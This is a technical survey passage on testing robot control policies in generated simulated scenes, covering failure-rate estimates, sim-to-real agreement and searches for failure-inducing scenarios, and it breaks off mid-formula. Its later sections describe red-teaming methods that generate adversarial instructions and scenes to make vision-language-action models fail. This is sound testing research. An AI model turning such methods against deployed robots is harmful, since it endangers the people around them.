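The result also depends on how people sort the failures. If they treat a spill beside the sink and a spill beside the counter as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. They need a fixed rule before they start. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if none of the fixes made so far would prevent it.

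They also give an upper limit that remains valid however often a tester checks the estimate. This matters because a tester who checks after every run and stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough will sometimes stop when it is low by chance.

The method works like a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value $u$. Each episode without a new failure increases the gambler's money slightly, and each new failure reduces it. If the true chance were $u$ or higher, the gambler would be very unlikely to become rich, so a large enough fortune rules out those values. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing bound adjusted for repeated checks. Li, Hays and colleagues did not test it on robots.

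The basic form of their guarantee requires test cases drawn from the conditions the system will meet in use. An extension allows a different source if the tester knows how it differs from those conditions, but nobody knows exactly how the kitchens a language model generates differ from real ones. *STADS* likewise limits its claims to inputs that its fuzzer can produce. The 6% is therefore the chance of a new kind of failure among scenarios from this generator. If the generator never fills the mug, none of the 200 failures will be a spill, and the estimate will be the same however often the robot spills coffee in use.

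## Where important failures drop out of a generated batch

Suppose a household robot spills coffee whenever it lifts a full mug over a box. A generated batch will reveal this only if the language model describes such a scene, the simulator can represent it, the validity checks don't reject it, the simulated robot spills as the real one would, and the success check counts the spill as a failure.

The losses multiply. The shares in this table are invented:

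| Step | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| The model describes a full mug behind a box | 2% of descriptions |
| The builder includes the coffee | 50% of those |
| The validity checks leave the scene unchanged | 60% of those |
| The simulated robot spills | 50% of those |
| The success check counts the spill | 70% of those |

Together, the two shares mean that 0.21% of the descriptions produce a spill the tester can see. A thousand descriptions would include about 20 of these scenes, and the real robot would spill in all of them. The tester would see about two spills on average, with a 12% chance of seeing none. If the simulator doesn't model liquid, the second share is zero and the tester will never see a spill, however large the batch.

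### Conditions the language model never describes

If a condition makes up a share $q$ of a generator's output, the probability that it is absent from $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is one in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of missing the condition, and a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including it. If $q$ is zero, no batch will include the condition, however large it is.

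A batch with no full mugs doesn't show whether the generator produces them rarely or never. If a thousand scenarios contain none, the rule of three implies only that $q$, the chance of a full mug in each scenario, is probably below about 0.3%. More scenarios will help if $q$ is 0.2%, but if it is zero, somebody has to change the generator. A tester can check whether full mugs are possible by reading a scene program, but not when a language model writes each description separately.

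Language models produce repetitive output, which makes $q$ very small for many unusual conditions, and the prompt can make it smaller. The prompts that Yang and colleagues publish for RoboLab limit the model to at most one or two large objects and require it to keep the main containers and trays 25 to 35 cm apart. These rules make a scene easier to build, but a model that follows them will hardly ever describe a counter where three large pans leave the gripper no room.

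### Conditions the simulator cannot represent

Yang and colleagues say that RoboLab does not fully capture the handling of cloth, cables and bags. It also has few tasks that need precise force control or a grip that gives way under pressure. A tester who asks for "tidy the kitchen" may therefore get mugs and boxes but no tea towel, and no plate that the robot must fit into a tight slot by feel.

Other simulators have similar gaps. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, reconstruct real rooms in simulation, but they say that current simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, list six earlier benchmarks for safe manipulation, five of which simulate only rigid objects, so a robot can't spill anything in them.

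The gap is narrowing. Peng and colleagues' own benchmark simulates fluids. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared policies on soft objects in simulation and reality, and their ranking stayed the same when the researchers ran many more simulated episodes. But a generator can use such physics only if its asset library includes objects prepared for it.

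### Scenes that the validity checks remove or repair

A validity check has to reject impossible scenes, but it may also reject difficult ones. This is an inference from how the software works, since Yang and colleagues don't report running a policy in the scenes that RoboLab rejected.

RoboLab's gravity check rejects scenes in which objects shift or fall. Some stacks of bowls in real kitchens stand only because of friction and the exact shape of each bowl. A simulated copy with simplified shapes may collapse, and RoboLab's standard repair advice then favours containers and smaller objects. The solver also places objects only within the middle 70% of a container's width and depth, so it wouldn't lean a mug on the rim of a bowl, where it is awkward to grasp.

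In an invented example, 5% of the described scenes are precarious, and a policy fails in 60% of those and 10% of the others. Without a filter, the policy fails 12.5% of the time, and precarious scenes cause 24% of its failures. If a filter removes nine in ten precarious scenes, the overall failure rate drops only to 10.3%, but precarious scenes now cause just 3% of the failures. A developer reading these results would have little reason to work on them.

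The loss may be smaller, because RoboLab's check removes only scenes that collapse when nobody touches them. A tower that stands until it is touched will pass. Many of the rejected scenes are also impossible. A tester could estimate the loss by keeping the rejected plans and having a person sort a sample of 50 into impossible and awkward. The tester could then build a few of the awkward scenes by hand and run the policy in them.

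Peng and colleagues handle a related problem without discarding anything. If a scene breaks a safety rule before the robot touches an object, they don't count the violation against the policy. A generator could treat slightly unstable scenes the same way, by recording what moved before first contact and judging the robot only on what happened afterwards.

### Failures that the success check accepts

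Even a perfect judge will accept a failure that the success check doesn't cover. Peng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 200 household tasks and tested each under five conditions. Each task has a safety rule separate from its goal, so a robot can succeed safely, succeed unsafely, fail safely or fail unsafely.

They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. For the mug, two such rules might be

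$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{tilted} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\,\text{push rack}\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ \text{mug released}.$$

Under the first rule, the mug must never be tilted too far. Under the second, the robot must not push in the rack until it has let go of the mug. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that reads the simulator's state at every step and switches permanently to "violated" if the rule is broken. The episode continues after a violation, so a robot can be marked as having both completed the task and broken a rule.

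Across more than 23,000 episodes, between 6% and 21% of the successful ones broke the safety rule, depending on the policy. Two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the rule, a difference that a tester comparing only success rates would have missed.

A safety rate can also mislead, because a policy that does nothing counts as safe. Policies without further training on these tasks scored 78% to 83% safe, mostly because they did nothing. In the episodes where they engaged with an object, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. After further training, the share of episodes in which π0.5 engaged with an object rose from 41% to 84%, and its violation rate in those episodes fell from 54% to 21%. Multiplying these figures gives an overall violation rate of 22% before training and 18% after, which barely shows how much safer the policy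 became when it acted. Testers should therefore measure the violation rate over only the episodes in which the policy engages with an object.

### Rare failures and severe failures

A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the robot leaves a mug on the counter or pours hot coffee over someone's hand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first happens in 5% of episodes and the second in one of 10,000. A batch of 1,000 episodes will contain about 50 forgotten mugs and has a 90% chance of containing no scald. A developer who fixes the most frequent failures first will start with the mugs and, unless the batch happens to include a scald, won't see that failure at all.

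The tester can reserve part of the batch for scenarios where a severe failure could occur, for example 200 with a person's hand near a full mug. This makes a scald much more likely to appear in testing if the robot is prone to causing one. But the failure rate in those 200 scenarios is not the rate in use, so the tester has to report it separately or give it less weight in the total.

Simulation may also be better at showing that a severe failure can happen than at estimating how often. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results in twelve matched cases. Task success correlated at 0.91, but the rate of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. The same kinds of unsafe outcome occurred on the real robot, but at different rates. With only twelve cases, the estimates are imprecise (a standard approximation puts the second correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6), and the real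 scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. Even so, a tester who finds one scald in 1,000 simulated attempts should take it seriously without assuming that the real robot will cause scalds at the same rate.

### The choice of what to vary

A batch can reveal a weakness only if the tester varies the factor that exposes it. Yin and colleagues changed five things separately in Genie Sim's robustness suite. These are the scores for π0.5:

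| What changed | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.750 | |
| Background and lighting | 0.709 | −0.041 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.689 | −0.061 |
| Image quality | 0.599 | −0.151 |
| Camera position | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.492 | −0.258 |

A tester who generated a thousand scenarios that varied only the background would conclude that π0.5 is robust, and would miss that it loses a third of its score when the robot's arm is moved before each episode.

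Yin and colleagues describe the baseline as one pick-and-place task, but all four policies' baseline scores equal their averages on a separate suite of ten instruction-following tasks. If the baseline came from those tasks, the change of task could explain part of each drop. The gap between new backgrounds and new starting poses would remain, because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

A small drop can also mean that a policy's score was already low. π0, an older policy, had the smallest average drop of the four, 0.057. But it started at 0.370 and had the lowest score under every change, so Yin and colleagues don't count this as robustness.

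RoboLab reports a similar result for π0.5. On two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes under different lighting, and in 85% or more with new backgrounds and table textures. It also succeeded in 85% when Yang and colleagues moved the external camera, but in only 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. A batch that moved only the external camera would have missed this drop, so "camera position" is too broad to treat as a single factor.

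Their table gives no success rate for the unaltered scenes, so it doesn't show how much each change reduced success. The results also differ between policies. Lighting hardly affected π0.5, but π0 succeeded in 70% of episodes in dim light and in none with strong shadows. A list of important factors drawn from testing one policy may therefore not apply to another.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, compared 15 changes on ten tasks with three policies, running 25 episodes for each combination. They measured the size of an effect as

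$$\text{RMSD}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^{\,p}_{m,t} - r^{\,\text{default}}_{m,t}\big)^2},$$

where $r_{m,t}$ is the average progress of policy $m$ on task $t$, with change $p$ or without it. Squaring the differences means that improvements count as much as losses. This matters because moving the camera sometimes improved a policy's score, and in a plain average the gains would have cancelled out some of the losses.

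Introducing an object the policy had never seen had the largest effect, followed by changing the object's position and adding extra objects to the scene. Lighting ranked fourteenth, and blur and contrast ranked last. Sedlacek and colleagues suggest that the policies handle changes in appearance well because their real training data came from many visual conditions. A policy trained in one laboratory could be much more sensitive to lighting.

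### RoboLab's sensitivity analysis

Testing one change at a time shows which factors matter, but not how far a camera can move before the robot starts to fail. RoboLab's sensitivity analysis addresses this by estimating which conditions the successful episodes tended to have.

The method rests on Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is the distance by which the camera has moved, then

$$p(\theta \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

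Yang and colleagues assume beforehand that every distance is equally likely, so $p(\theta)$ is constant and the result is proportional to the success rate at each distance. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of episodes when the camera has moved less than 2 cm, 45% at 2 to 4 cm, and 15% at 4 to 6 cm. Then 60% of its successes will come from the first range, 30% from the second, and 10% from the third. If the camera's position made no difference, each range would account for a third of the successes.

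RoboLab trains a neural network to estimate the distribution because it may have to handle several factors at once, some continuous, such as distance, and some discrete, such as the table's material. With only one factor and plenty of episodes, a tester could count instead. The software gives more weight to conditions that occur less often in the test data. To combine moving and turning in one number, it adds the displacement in metres to the rotation in radians, so moving a camera 10 cm counts the same as turning it by about 6 degrees.

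Every policy succeeded mostly when the wrist camera moved only slightly, while the external camera could move further. Success was also most common with objects about half a metre from the robot, probably because of the arm's reach.

The analysis shows how the success rates in the three ranges compare with each other, but not how high they are. A robot that succeeded 9%, 4.5% and 1.5% of the time in those ranges would produce the same 60%, 30% and 10% as the robot in the example, so the tester also needs the success rates themselves. Like any analysis of this kind, the analysis covers only factors that somebody varied.

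### Agreement with scores from real robots

Yin and colleagues ran the same tests in Genie Sim and on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on four sets of training data and tried each version on four tasks, with 50 trials in simulation and 50 in reality. A straight line through the 16 pairs of scores accounts for 93% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.931$).

The simulated scores are also close to the real ones in absolute terms. The 16 published pairs give an average gap of about 0.05 and a maximum of 0.13. On every task, the simulated scores rank the four versions in the same order as the real scores, apart from one tie.

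However, all 16 configurations came from one base policy, and their training sets ranged from 200 to 1,500 episodes, which makes the versions fairly easy to tell apart. Yin and colleagues also set up the real scenes to match the simulated ones. The robustness suite used the Agibot G2 instead of the G1, and they report no real trials for it, so nobody has shown that a real G2 would lose 0.26 from a changed starting pose.

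Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab with RoboArena, in which laboratories compare policies on real robots without knowing which is which. RoboArena converts the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. The four policies with scores on both benchmarks ranked in the same order on each, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The Pearson correlation was 0.68, which four points could easily produce by chance ($p = 0.32$), though the relationship between Elo scores and success rates needn't be linear.

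Neither comparison includes freely generated scenarios. People made RoboLab's 120 benchmark tasks by hand, and Genie Sim's four tasks had matching real setups. A scene invented by a language model has no real counterpart, so to validate a generator, a team would have to draw scenes at random from its output, build them with real furniture and objects, and run several policies both in simulation and in the real copies.

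PolaRiS compares simulated and real performance directly. Jain and colleagues scanned six real environments, rebuilt them in simulation and ran several policies in each, with 20 real episodes and 50 simulated ones per policy. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.9, and the lowest for a single environment was 0.81. The correlation with RoboArena was 0.98. LIBERO predicted real performance poorly in the same study, because nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it while their real performance ranged from weak to strong.

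Jain and colleagues got this agreement only after giving each policy a short round of further training, with a tenth of the data coming from simulated scenes other than the test scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much of it lowered the agreement again. The extra training also means that the policy tested in the simulator is not quite the one the developer will install on the robot.

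They also combined a real robot with a simulator to find the source of the mismatch. When a policy saw real camera images but its movements followed simulated physics, its performance didn't drop. When it saw simulated images but moved a real arm, performance dropped by about 25%. So for rigid objects, the images were the main problem. The experiment tested one policy on three tasks without liquids, so it doesn't show that simulated coffee would behave correctly.

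*WorldComposer* (2026) comes somewhat closer to generated scenes, though it still starts from real ones. It uses "digital cousins", simulated scenes that resemble a real place without copying it exactly, and reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success on three tasks.

A simulator's agreement with real robots can look stronger in its own paper than in an outside test. Sedlacek and colleagues validated REALM on nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes and found strong correlations under each of the changes they checked. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) then compared REALM and two other simulators with real robots, using five policies and nine tasks. REALM had the highest average rank correlation at 0.70, compared with 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. These figures are rough, because with five policies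 about 12% of random orderings would reach 0.70 on a single comparison. Light fine-tuning in the simulator raised REALM's average to 0.88.

The same study checked whether each kind of change hurts as much in simulation as in reality. For each policy, it scored a change as

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - S_d}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $S_d$ is the success rate under change $d$, and $S_{\text{best}}$ and $S_{\text{worst}}$ are the policy's highest and lowest success rates under any of the changes. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. These are the averages over the policies:

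| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

A developer using VLA-Arena would work on layout first and treat unseen objects as a fairly minor problem, although unseen objects were the most harmful change on the real robot. SIMPLER would give the developer no results for unseen objects.

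Changes in appearance hurt the real robot's performance least. But appearance is among the easiest things for a generator to vary, because new lighting or wall colours don't require objects to be repositioned and can't make them fall over. A batch of a thousand different-looking kitchens may therefore vary mostly in the ways least likely to make these policies fail.

Jeon and Ye found that their video-based simulator agreed better with RoboArena when they included more trials from more varied environments and tasks. When agreement is weak, simulation can be useless for estimating a success rate. Li and colleagues' survey cites a study in which simulated and real results correlated weakly, and adding simulated episodes to the real ones did not make the estimate more precise.

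### Whether the same failures occur

Two sets of results can have the same success rate but different failures. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a small robot arm, detects such differences by comparing each simulated episode with its matched real one. The outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

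One policy, GR00T N1.7, put an object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. The real robot failed more often mainly because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved more easily when touched. A wrong mass for one object can therefore hide a failure even if the rest of the scene is right. Many of the larger objects were also 10% to 30% smaller in simulation than in reality.

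*SO-101 Bench* concludes that simulated success rates are an upper bound on real ones, while comparisons between policies carry over to real robots. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing a policy but less reliable for finding failures, because far more failures occur only on the real robot than only in simulation.

Even when the simulated and real robots both fail, they may fail for different reasons. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which tests policies in a video model, puts each episode into one of four categories: no failure, following the instruction wrongly, failing to lift the object, or failing to place it. It then checks whether the simulated and real episodes fall into the same category. Small errors in the predicted video build up as the policy reacts to them, so a robot that dropped the mug at the rack in the real episode may appear never to have picked it up in the simulated one. A developer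 would then try to fix the grasp instead of the placement.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) applies a similar test to seven world models. It checks whether they reproduce why a failure happens, at what stage it happens, and where the boundary lies between conditions that lead to success and those that lead to failure. Models that matched the reference results on success and failure did not necessarily match them on these points. The boundary matters especially for generated batches, because a tester may want to know how close to the edge of the counter a mug can stand before the robot knocks it off.

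Rebuilding only the scenes that the simulated robot failed will catch false alarms, but it will miss scenes that the simulated robot passes and the real robot fails. Most of the disagreements in *SO-101 Bench* were of this second kind. The tester should therefore also rebuild a random sample of the scenes that the simulated robot passed. If the real robot passes all 60 scenes in such a sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of hidden failures among the simulated passes.

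## Searching for scenarios that make the robot fail

Most of the generators described so far write the whole batch before the robot runs. If the first fifty episodes show that the robot tilts the mug further whenever it lifts it over something, the other 950 scenarios stay as they were. A search uses each result to choose the next scenario:

1. Propose a scenario, such as a full mug behind a low box.
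2. Run the policy in it, several times if its movements are partly random.
3. Score how close the robot came to failing.
4. Feed the scenario and its score back to the program or model that makes the proposals.
5. Propose another scenario, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The score in step 3 should be finer than pass or fail. Suppose coffee spills once the mug tilts by 30 degrees. A robot that tilts it by 10 degrees over a low box and by 25 degrees over a taller one passes both tests. A pass/fail score would rate the two scenarios the same, but scoring each episode by its largest tilt would direct the search toward even taller boxes. Where no such measure exists, the tester can run each scenario several times and use the share of failures as the score, but four runs allow only five different scores.

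### Adaptive stress testing

Searches like this are older than today's language models. In adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described in a 2020 journal article, an algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft. It learns by trial and error which series of disturbances leads to a failure, and it looks for the most probable one:

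$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the episode ends in failure}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $p$ is the probability of that disturbance in that state. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole series. An episode that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with how far the system stayed from failing. If the robot spills after either two small nudges with a probability of 0.1 each or one violent shove with a probability of 0.001, the method favors the nudges, because their combined probability is 0.01.

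Before running a search, the tester has to list every possible disturbance and its probability. A search over nudges and sensor noise will never produce a scenario with a child's hand next to the mug. A language model can suggest the hand without anyone having listed it, and its suggestions tend to be plausible because it has learned from descriptions of real situations. Its scenarios are also easier for people to review, since "a child reaches for the mug as the robot lifts it" is clearer than a table of forces. However, the scenarios come with no reliable estimate of how often they occur in real kitchens.

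### Embodied red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, applied it to the instructions that robots receive. They look for a set of instructions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) - \text{Div}(\{c_1, \dots, c_N\}),$$

where $R$ is the success rate of policy $\pi$ with an instruction and Div measures how varied the set is. Every instruction must also be feasible in the scene.

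The vision-language model GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and the name of the task, and writes instructions that should describe the task correctly but be hard for the robot. The software generates five sets of instructions and keeps the most varied one. It then runs the robot's policy on that set and adds the instructions that caused failures to the prompt as examples for the next round.

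Two policies that completed about 90% of tasks on the CALVIN benchmark did much worse with these instructions, and worse still after the instructions were refined through rounds of feedback. The feedback came from only one policy, but the refined instructions made both fail more often. A tester may therefore be able to search with a fast policy and reuse the findings on a slow one.

In the method's best-known result, the vision-language-action model OpenVLA picked up a Coke can 76.0% of the time with the standard instruction and 30.8% of the time with generated ones. GPT-4o wrote all of the generated instructions in the first round, before receiving any feedback, so this result doesn't show that searching helps.

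Errors in the generated instructions also cause some of the failures. For the task of turning on a light bulb, one instruction told the robot to flip the switch "to turn off the lightbulb". Another, for pushing an object into a drawer, only told it to open the drawer. A robot that followed either instruction would fail the success check. Feedback can multiply such errors, because the robot fails almost every time it gets a wrong instruction, and instructions that cause failures become examples for the next round. The software should therefore check that an instruction is valid before feeding it back.

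Two methods from 2026, DAERT and Q-DIG, also search over instructions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* that Q-DIG looks for instructions that describe the task accurately but still make a VLA fail. However, a search over wording can't change the physical scene, such as whether a mug is empty or full.

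### RVSG and people in a warehouse

*Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) presents RVSG, a system that tests a robot by changing what happens around it. Wu, Lu and colleagues developed RVSG with the Spanish company PAL Robotics and tested one of the company's wheeled robots in a simulated warehouse. The tester supplies a labelled map, a route and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from other objects. GPT-4.1 then describes a situation that could make the robot break the requirement, gives two simulated people jobs, and converts the jobs into paths on a grid. It also checks and corrects its plan. Separate software moves the people and makes them react to the robot.

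After each run, the model receives everyone's positions and the score, and revises the people's paths without changing the situation. After four revisions, it receives a record of all earlier situations with their scores and writes a different one. This repeats until there are ten situations.

Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with a version that had neither feedback nor memory, on five routes:

| Requirement | Score | Routes with a worse score under RVSG | Routes with more varied movements under RVSG |
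|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | average distance to the nearest object | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stay stable | how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Arrive promptly | time to reach the goal | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A test is more successful when the robot scores worse. In the search for collisions, the number of times the robot ran into a person rose from 0.7 to 8.0 on one route. The effect on delays was much smaller, at 2% to 7%.

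The written descriptions became more varied on every route, but in the search for collisions, the movements of the people and the robot became less varied on every route. GPT-4.1 was writing different stories about people who walked in similar ways, so a tester who judged variety by reading the descriptions would have overestimated it. Wu and colleagues say that the unguided version sometimes revealed rare but potentially critical cases that the guided search missed, and suggest combining the two.

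The distance score averages over the whole route, so a person who walks beside the robot for a minute counts for more than one who steps in front of it for half a second. The smallest distance in each episode would probably guide a search for collisions better.

### Working backwards with ReGen

A tester can also begin with what the robot does and ask what could have caused it. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a behaviour such as "the vehicle stopped abruptly". GPT-4o proposes events that could have caused it, such as a car door opening or an ambulance approaching, and then selects the plausible ones. The software adds these to a graph and can repeat the process to find their causes. The model then attaches objects to each event and properties to each object, such as a siren on the ambulance, using only objects in the simulator. Finally, it writes a small program of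 states and conditions for each chain of events, and a constraint solver works out positions and speeds.

In the mug example, the behaviour could be "the robot spilled coffee". The graph might lead back to a full mug, then to a box the robot had to lift it over, or to a person who bumped the arm. This method suits a tester who has seen one failure and wants to know where else it could occur.

ReGen doesn't feed test results back into generation, so the causes GPT-4o proposes are guesses about what would make some robot behave this way. The robot under test might carry full mugs perfectly and spill for another reason. To turn ReGen into a search in the sense of the five steps, a tester would have to run its environments and tell the model which ones produced the behaviour.

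Nguyen and colleagues did run driving policies in ReGen's environments, and compared the collision rates with those of ChatScene, the system that assembles driving scenes from stored code:

| Situation | ChatScene | ReGen |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 89% | 90% |
| Obstacle while turning | 70% | 83% |
| Changing lanes | 95% | 96% |
| Passing a vehicle | 79% | 77% |

ReGen and ChatScene differ clearly only in the turning scenarios. For passing a vehicle, two older methods did better than both, at 87%. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the environments to confirm that none made a collision inevitable, which makes these rates more meaningful. ReGen's main advantage is variety. In most ChatScene scenarios, something crosses in front of the car, whereas ReGen also produced a crowd of protesters and a vehicle travelling the wrong way.

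When a scenario is generated from a behaviour that is the correct response to it, that behaviour is also the right answer to the test. For example, if the starting behaviour is a car stopping and the generated scenario has an ambulance approaching, a planner that drives on has failed. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4o images from 30 ReGen scenarios, and it chose the right action in 63% of them, compared with 87% and 90% on two existing driving datasets. The models they tested often chose to slow down, even where the car should have changed lanes to avoid debris.

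About a fifth of attempts to generate an environment failed. Most failures in driving came from programs that set too many conditions at once, and most in household scenes came from the model relying on moving parts that the objects lacked, such as a shelf that opens. ReGen also simplifies what it can't simulate, so "Open the door to let the pet in" produces a motionless animal outside a door.

### Predicting where a VLA will fail

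Some of the strongest recent results come from searches that change numbers instead of writing descriptions. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, train a small model to predict failures while the test is running. The task is to pick up one of seven objects, and the search chooses the object, its position and its orientation. After each episode, the software retrains the predictor on all results so far, generates new candidate scenes and selects one to run. One version scores each candidate as

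$$\text{score} = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d, \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(0.85,\ \tfrac{i}{N}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted chance of failure, $d$ is the scaled distance from the most similar scene already tested, $i$ is the number of the current scene and $N$ is the total.

Suppose one candidate scene has a 0.8 chance of making the robot fail but closely resembles an earlier scene ($d = 0.2$), while another has a 0.4 chance and is quite different ($d = 0.7$). Halfway through the test, they score 0.50 and 0.55, so the search picks the second. At scene 170 of 200, they score 0.71 and 0.45, so it picks the first.

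Each run tested 200 scenes, and Kanwal and colleagues repeated every run ten times. These are the average failure rates, with the best version of the search for each policy:

| Policy | Random scenes | Scenes chosen only for variety | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

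Choosing scenes only for variety hardly increased the failure rate, so most of the increase came from the predictor. OpenVLA already failed in nearly every scene, so its failure rate could not rise much.

For GR00T N1.6, the search found 131 failures, compared with about 71 in the random scenes. But the share of the work surface where at least one failure occurred rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%, because many of the additional failures were in areas where the random scenes had already produced some. These additional examples could help a developer repair a known failure, but they help a tester find new kinds of failure far less than the failure rates suggest.

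### Rewarding new failures with Q-DEG

Zhao and colleagues make variety part of the search. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 parameters of a LIBERO scene, including the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the background colour. It is a quality diversity method, which means it looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. Here, a good solution is a scene in which the policy often fails.

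The software sorts scenes by the policy's internal activity at the start of an episode, just before the network outputs a movement. It reduces this activity to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell in a 100 × 100 grid. Scenes that look different to a person but produce similar activity fall into the same cell. The search maximises the sum of the highest failure rate in each occupied cell, so another scene in the same cell raises the total only if its failure rate is higher.

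To guide the search, each cell also has a threshold $t$, which starts at zero. A scene with failure rate $P$ scores $P - t$. If $P$ is above $t$, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards $P$. If the first scene in a cell has a 75% failure rate, it scores 0.75. After ten such scenes, the next scores only 0.26, so the search does better by trying other cells.

The scenes must also remain valid. If a task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search moves the two apart, an optimiser makes the smallest change that brings them back together, and the reward falls by the size of that change. The search also runs every scene four times. If the policy fails all four, the search gives the scene a failure rate of zero, because it has no success to prove that the scene is possible.

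A search that doesn't control difficulty can waste most of its episodes. Zhao and colleagues drew all 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges. With 3,200 episodes, enough for 800 scenes, they found an average of 179 scenes in which π0.5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, 29 such scenes for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. The policies failed consistently in most of the scenes.

For the two weaker policies, a search that maximised only the failure rate found about as many useful scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the strongest of the three, Q-DEG found both more useful scenes and more varied ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is because an unusual scene can lead the search to others that a narrower search would never reach.

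The rule about four failures suits a search meant to collect successful episodes for retraining the policy, but it suits testing less well. A robot that spills every time it lifts a full mug over a box would fail all four runs, and the search would treat the scene as worthless. Even a scene where the robot fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of producing four failures in a row. A tester should keep such scenes and check whether the task is possible in another way, such as running a different policy or a scripted solution.

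Sorting by activity at the start has another drawback. If the camera can't see into the mug, a full mug and an empty one will produce the same activity and share a cell, although only the full one can spill.

Retraining appears to fix many of the failures. π0.5's success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on Q-DEG scenes that Zhao and colleagues had kept out of training. Its success rate on the standard tasks fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

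### Repeated and unrealistic failures

A search rewarded only for finding failures tends to return to the first weakness it finds. This probably happened with AV-Fuzzer, which found many driving collisions but only four types. Embodied red teaming, RVSG, FATE-VLA and Q-DEG therefore reward or request variety, but scenarios that vary in wording, position or network activity can still fail for the same reason. Having people sort the failures is a more direct check. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tests robots that navigate by written instructions, people sorted 100 failures from its own search and 100 from the best competing method into eight types. If 90 of 100 spills have the same cause, the tester should count them as one finding.

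Searches also find flaws in the simulator. For example, an error in a simulated mug's collision shape might make it slip from the gripper whenever it stands at exactly 45 degrees. A search for dropped mugs will soon produce a batch full of mugs at that angle, while random sampling would rarely trigger the error. Limits on each factor, repairs and a preference for probable disturbances all help, but they don't correct the collision shape.

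The tester therefore has to recreate a sample of the failures with a real robot, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the hand and the scissors. Kanwal and colleagues worked only in simulation. Zhao and colleagues used a real arm to compare retrained policies but did not recreate the failing scenes with it.

### From the search's failure rate to the rate in use

GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and 65.3% of scenes chosen by the search. The policy was the same in both, so a search's failure rate depends as much on how it chooses scenes as on the robot. The 35.6% isn't the failure rate to expect in real use either, because the random scenes were simulated tables with seven randomly placed objects.

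Importance weighting can correct for the choice of scenes if the tester knows two probabilities. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. With $f(x_i)$ equal to 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 if it passed, the estimated failure rate in use is

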